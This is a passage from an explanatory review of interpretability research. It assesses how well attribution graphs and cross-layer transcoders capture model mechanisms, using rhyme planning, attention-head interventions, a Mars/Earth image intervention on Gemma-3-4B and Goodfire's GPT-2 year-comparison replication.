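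A model that plans a line around its last word should also choose earlier words that lead up to it. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines, so the different wording of the steered line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better. The features therefore determine the rhyme ahead of time, but the researchers found no strong evidence that the models plan the whole line around it.

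### When attention is free to change

The couplets also provide a rare test of the influence that frozen graphs leave out. In the graphs, rhyme features at the end of the first line activate similar features in the second line through attention heads. Hanna and Ameisen suspected that other features, marking that a line is about to end, make those heads attend to the first line.

The first experiment changed the "near end of line" features while the models wrote freely. Multiplying the features by five made all models except the smallest rhyme more than two tokens early. Multiplying them by −5 reduced rhyming accuracy to below 20% on couplets that had all rhymed before, again in all models except the smallest.

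These experiments show that the features matter, but not that they act through attention. To test this, the researchers compared the model's attention patterns with and without strong suppression of the features, and picked the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most. They then left the features alone and changed only these heads, moving their attention from the end of the first line to the start of the text, as suppressing the features had done.

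Rhyming accuracy again fell far below its original 100%, though it remained 20 to 30% higher than after suppressing the features directly. The features therefore seem to act partly by changing where these five heads attend. The rest of their effect may involve other heads or the MLPs. Making the same change to five other heads would show how specific the result is to these five.

Freezing attention during the intervention would have hidden this part of the mechanism. Kamath and colleagues changed features in Haiku only where heads compute their attention scores, and their results support the same conclusion for other tasks.

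### Tests that don't involve the original MLPs

Some studies support their graphs with interventions on the substitute model. Yang and colleagues built two graphs for the image-and-text model Gemma-3-4B, using the phrase "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars in one and a picture of Earth in the other. They suppressed the visual Mars features in the middle layers of the first graph and activated the Earth features from the second. Later features and the final output changed to Earth-related concepts.

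They present such experiments as evidence that their circuits are causal. But they ran all of them on a version of the model with transcoders in place of the MLPs, and judged the results qualitatively. The experiment shows that the features have the expected effects in the substitute model, and it supports the labels "Mars" and "Earth". It doesn't show that Gemma's own MLPs would respond the same way. The CLT that replaced a two-step XOR circuit with a lookup table would also pass such a test, because removing one of its features changes its output as its graph predicts.

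Another test compares a graph with a mechanism already worked out by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a two-digit number greater than 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that particular MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

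Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, built a graph for the 1711 prompt, and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs. It then varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and calculated which final years each feature promoted. If a feature works like the known neurons, the years it promotes should shift with the starting year.

The match was only partial. The feature with the strongest edge to the output "18" promoted years above 12, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another feature contributed only for starting years from 06 to 14. A third contributed only for 11, which looks more like a lookup-table entry than a comparison. The feature ranked 14th of 137 for one output promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire also found features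 with no clear counterpart in the known circuit, including one that promotes even numbers after odd ones.

These differences don't prove the graph wrong about the prompt it was built for. When the starting year is 11, a feature that always promotes years above 12 pushes toward correct answers. Goodfire notes that it selected features from a single prompt, whereas the earlier study combined evidence from many, so using more prompts might filter out irrelevant features. It adds that calculating each feature's effect on the output in isolation ignores how features interact.

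The comparison suggests that the CLT may divide the task differently from the model's neurons, using many narrow features instead of a few general ones. Goodfire didn't intervene on the features, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-2 responds to changes in them as the graph implies. One way to test this would be to remove the same feature from the original model on prompts with different starting years and check whether its effect on later layers changes with the year as the CLT predicts.
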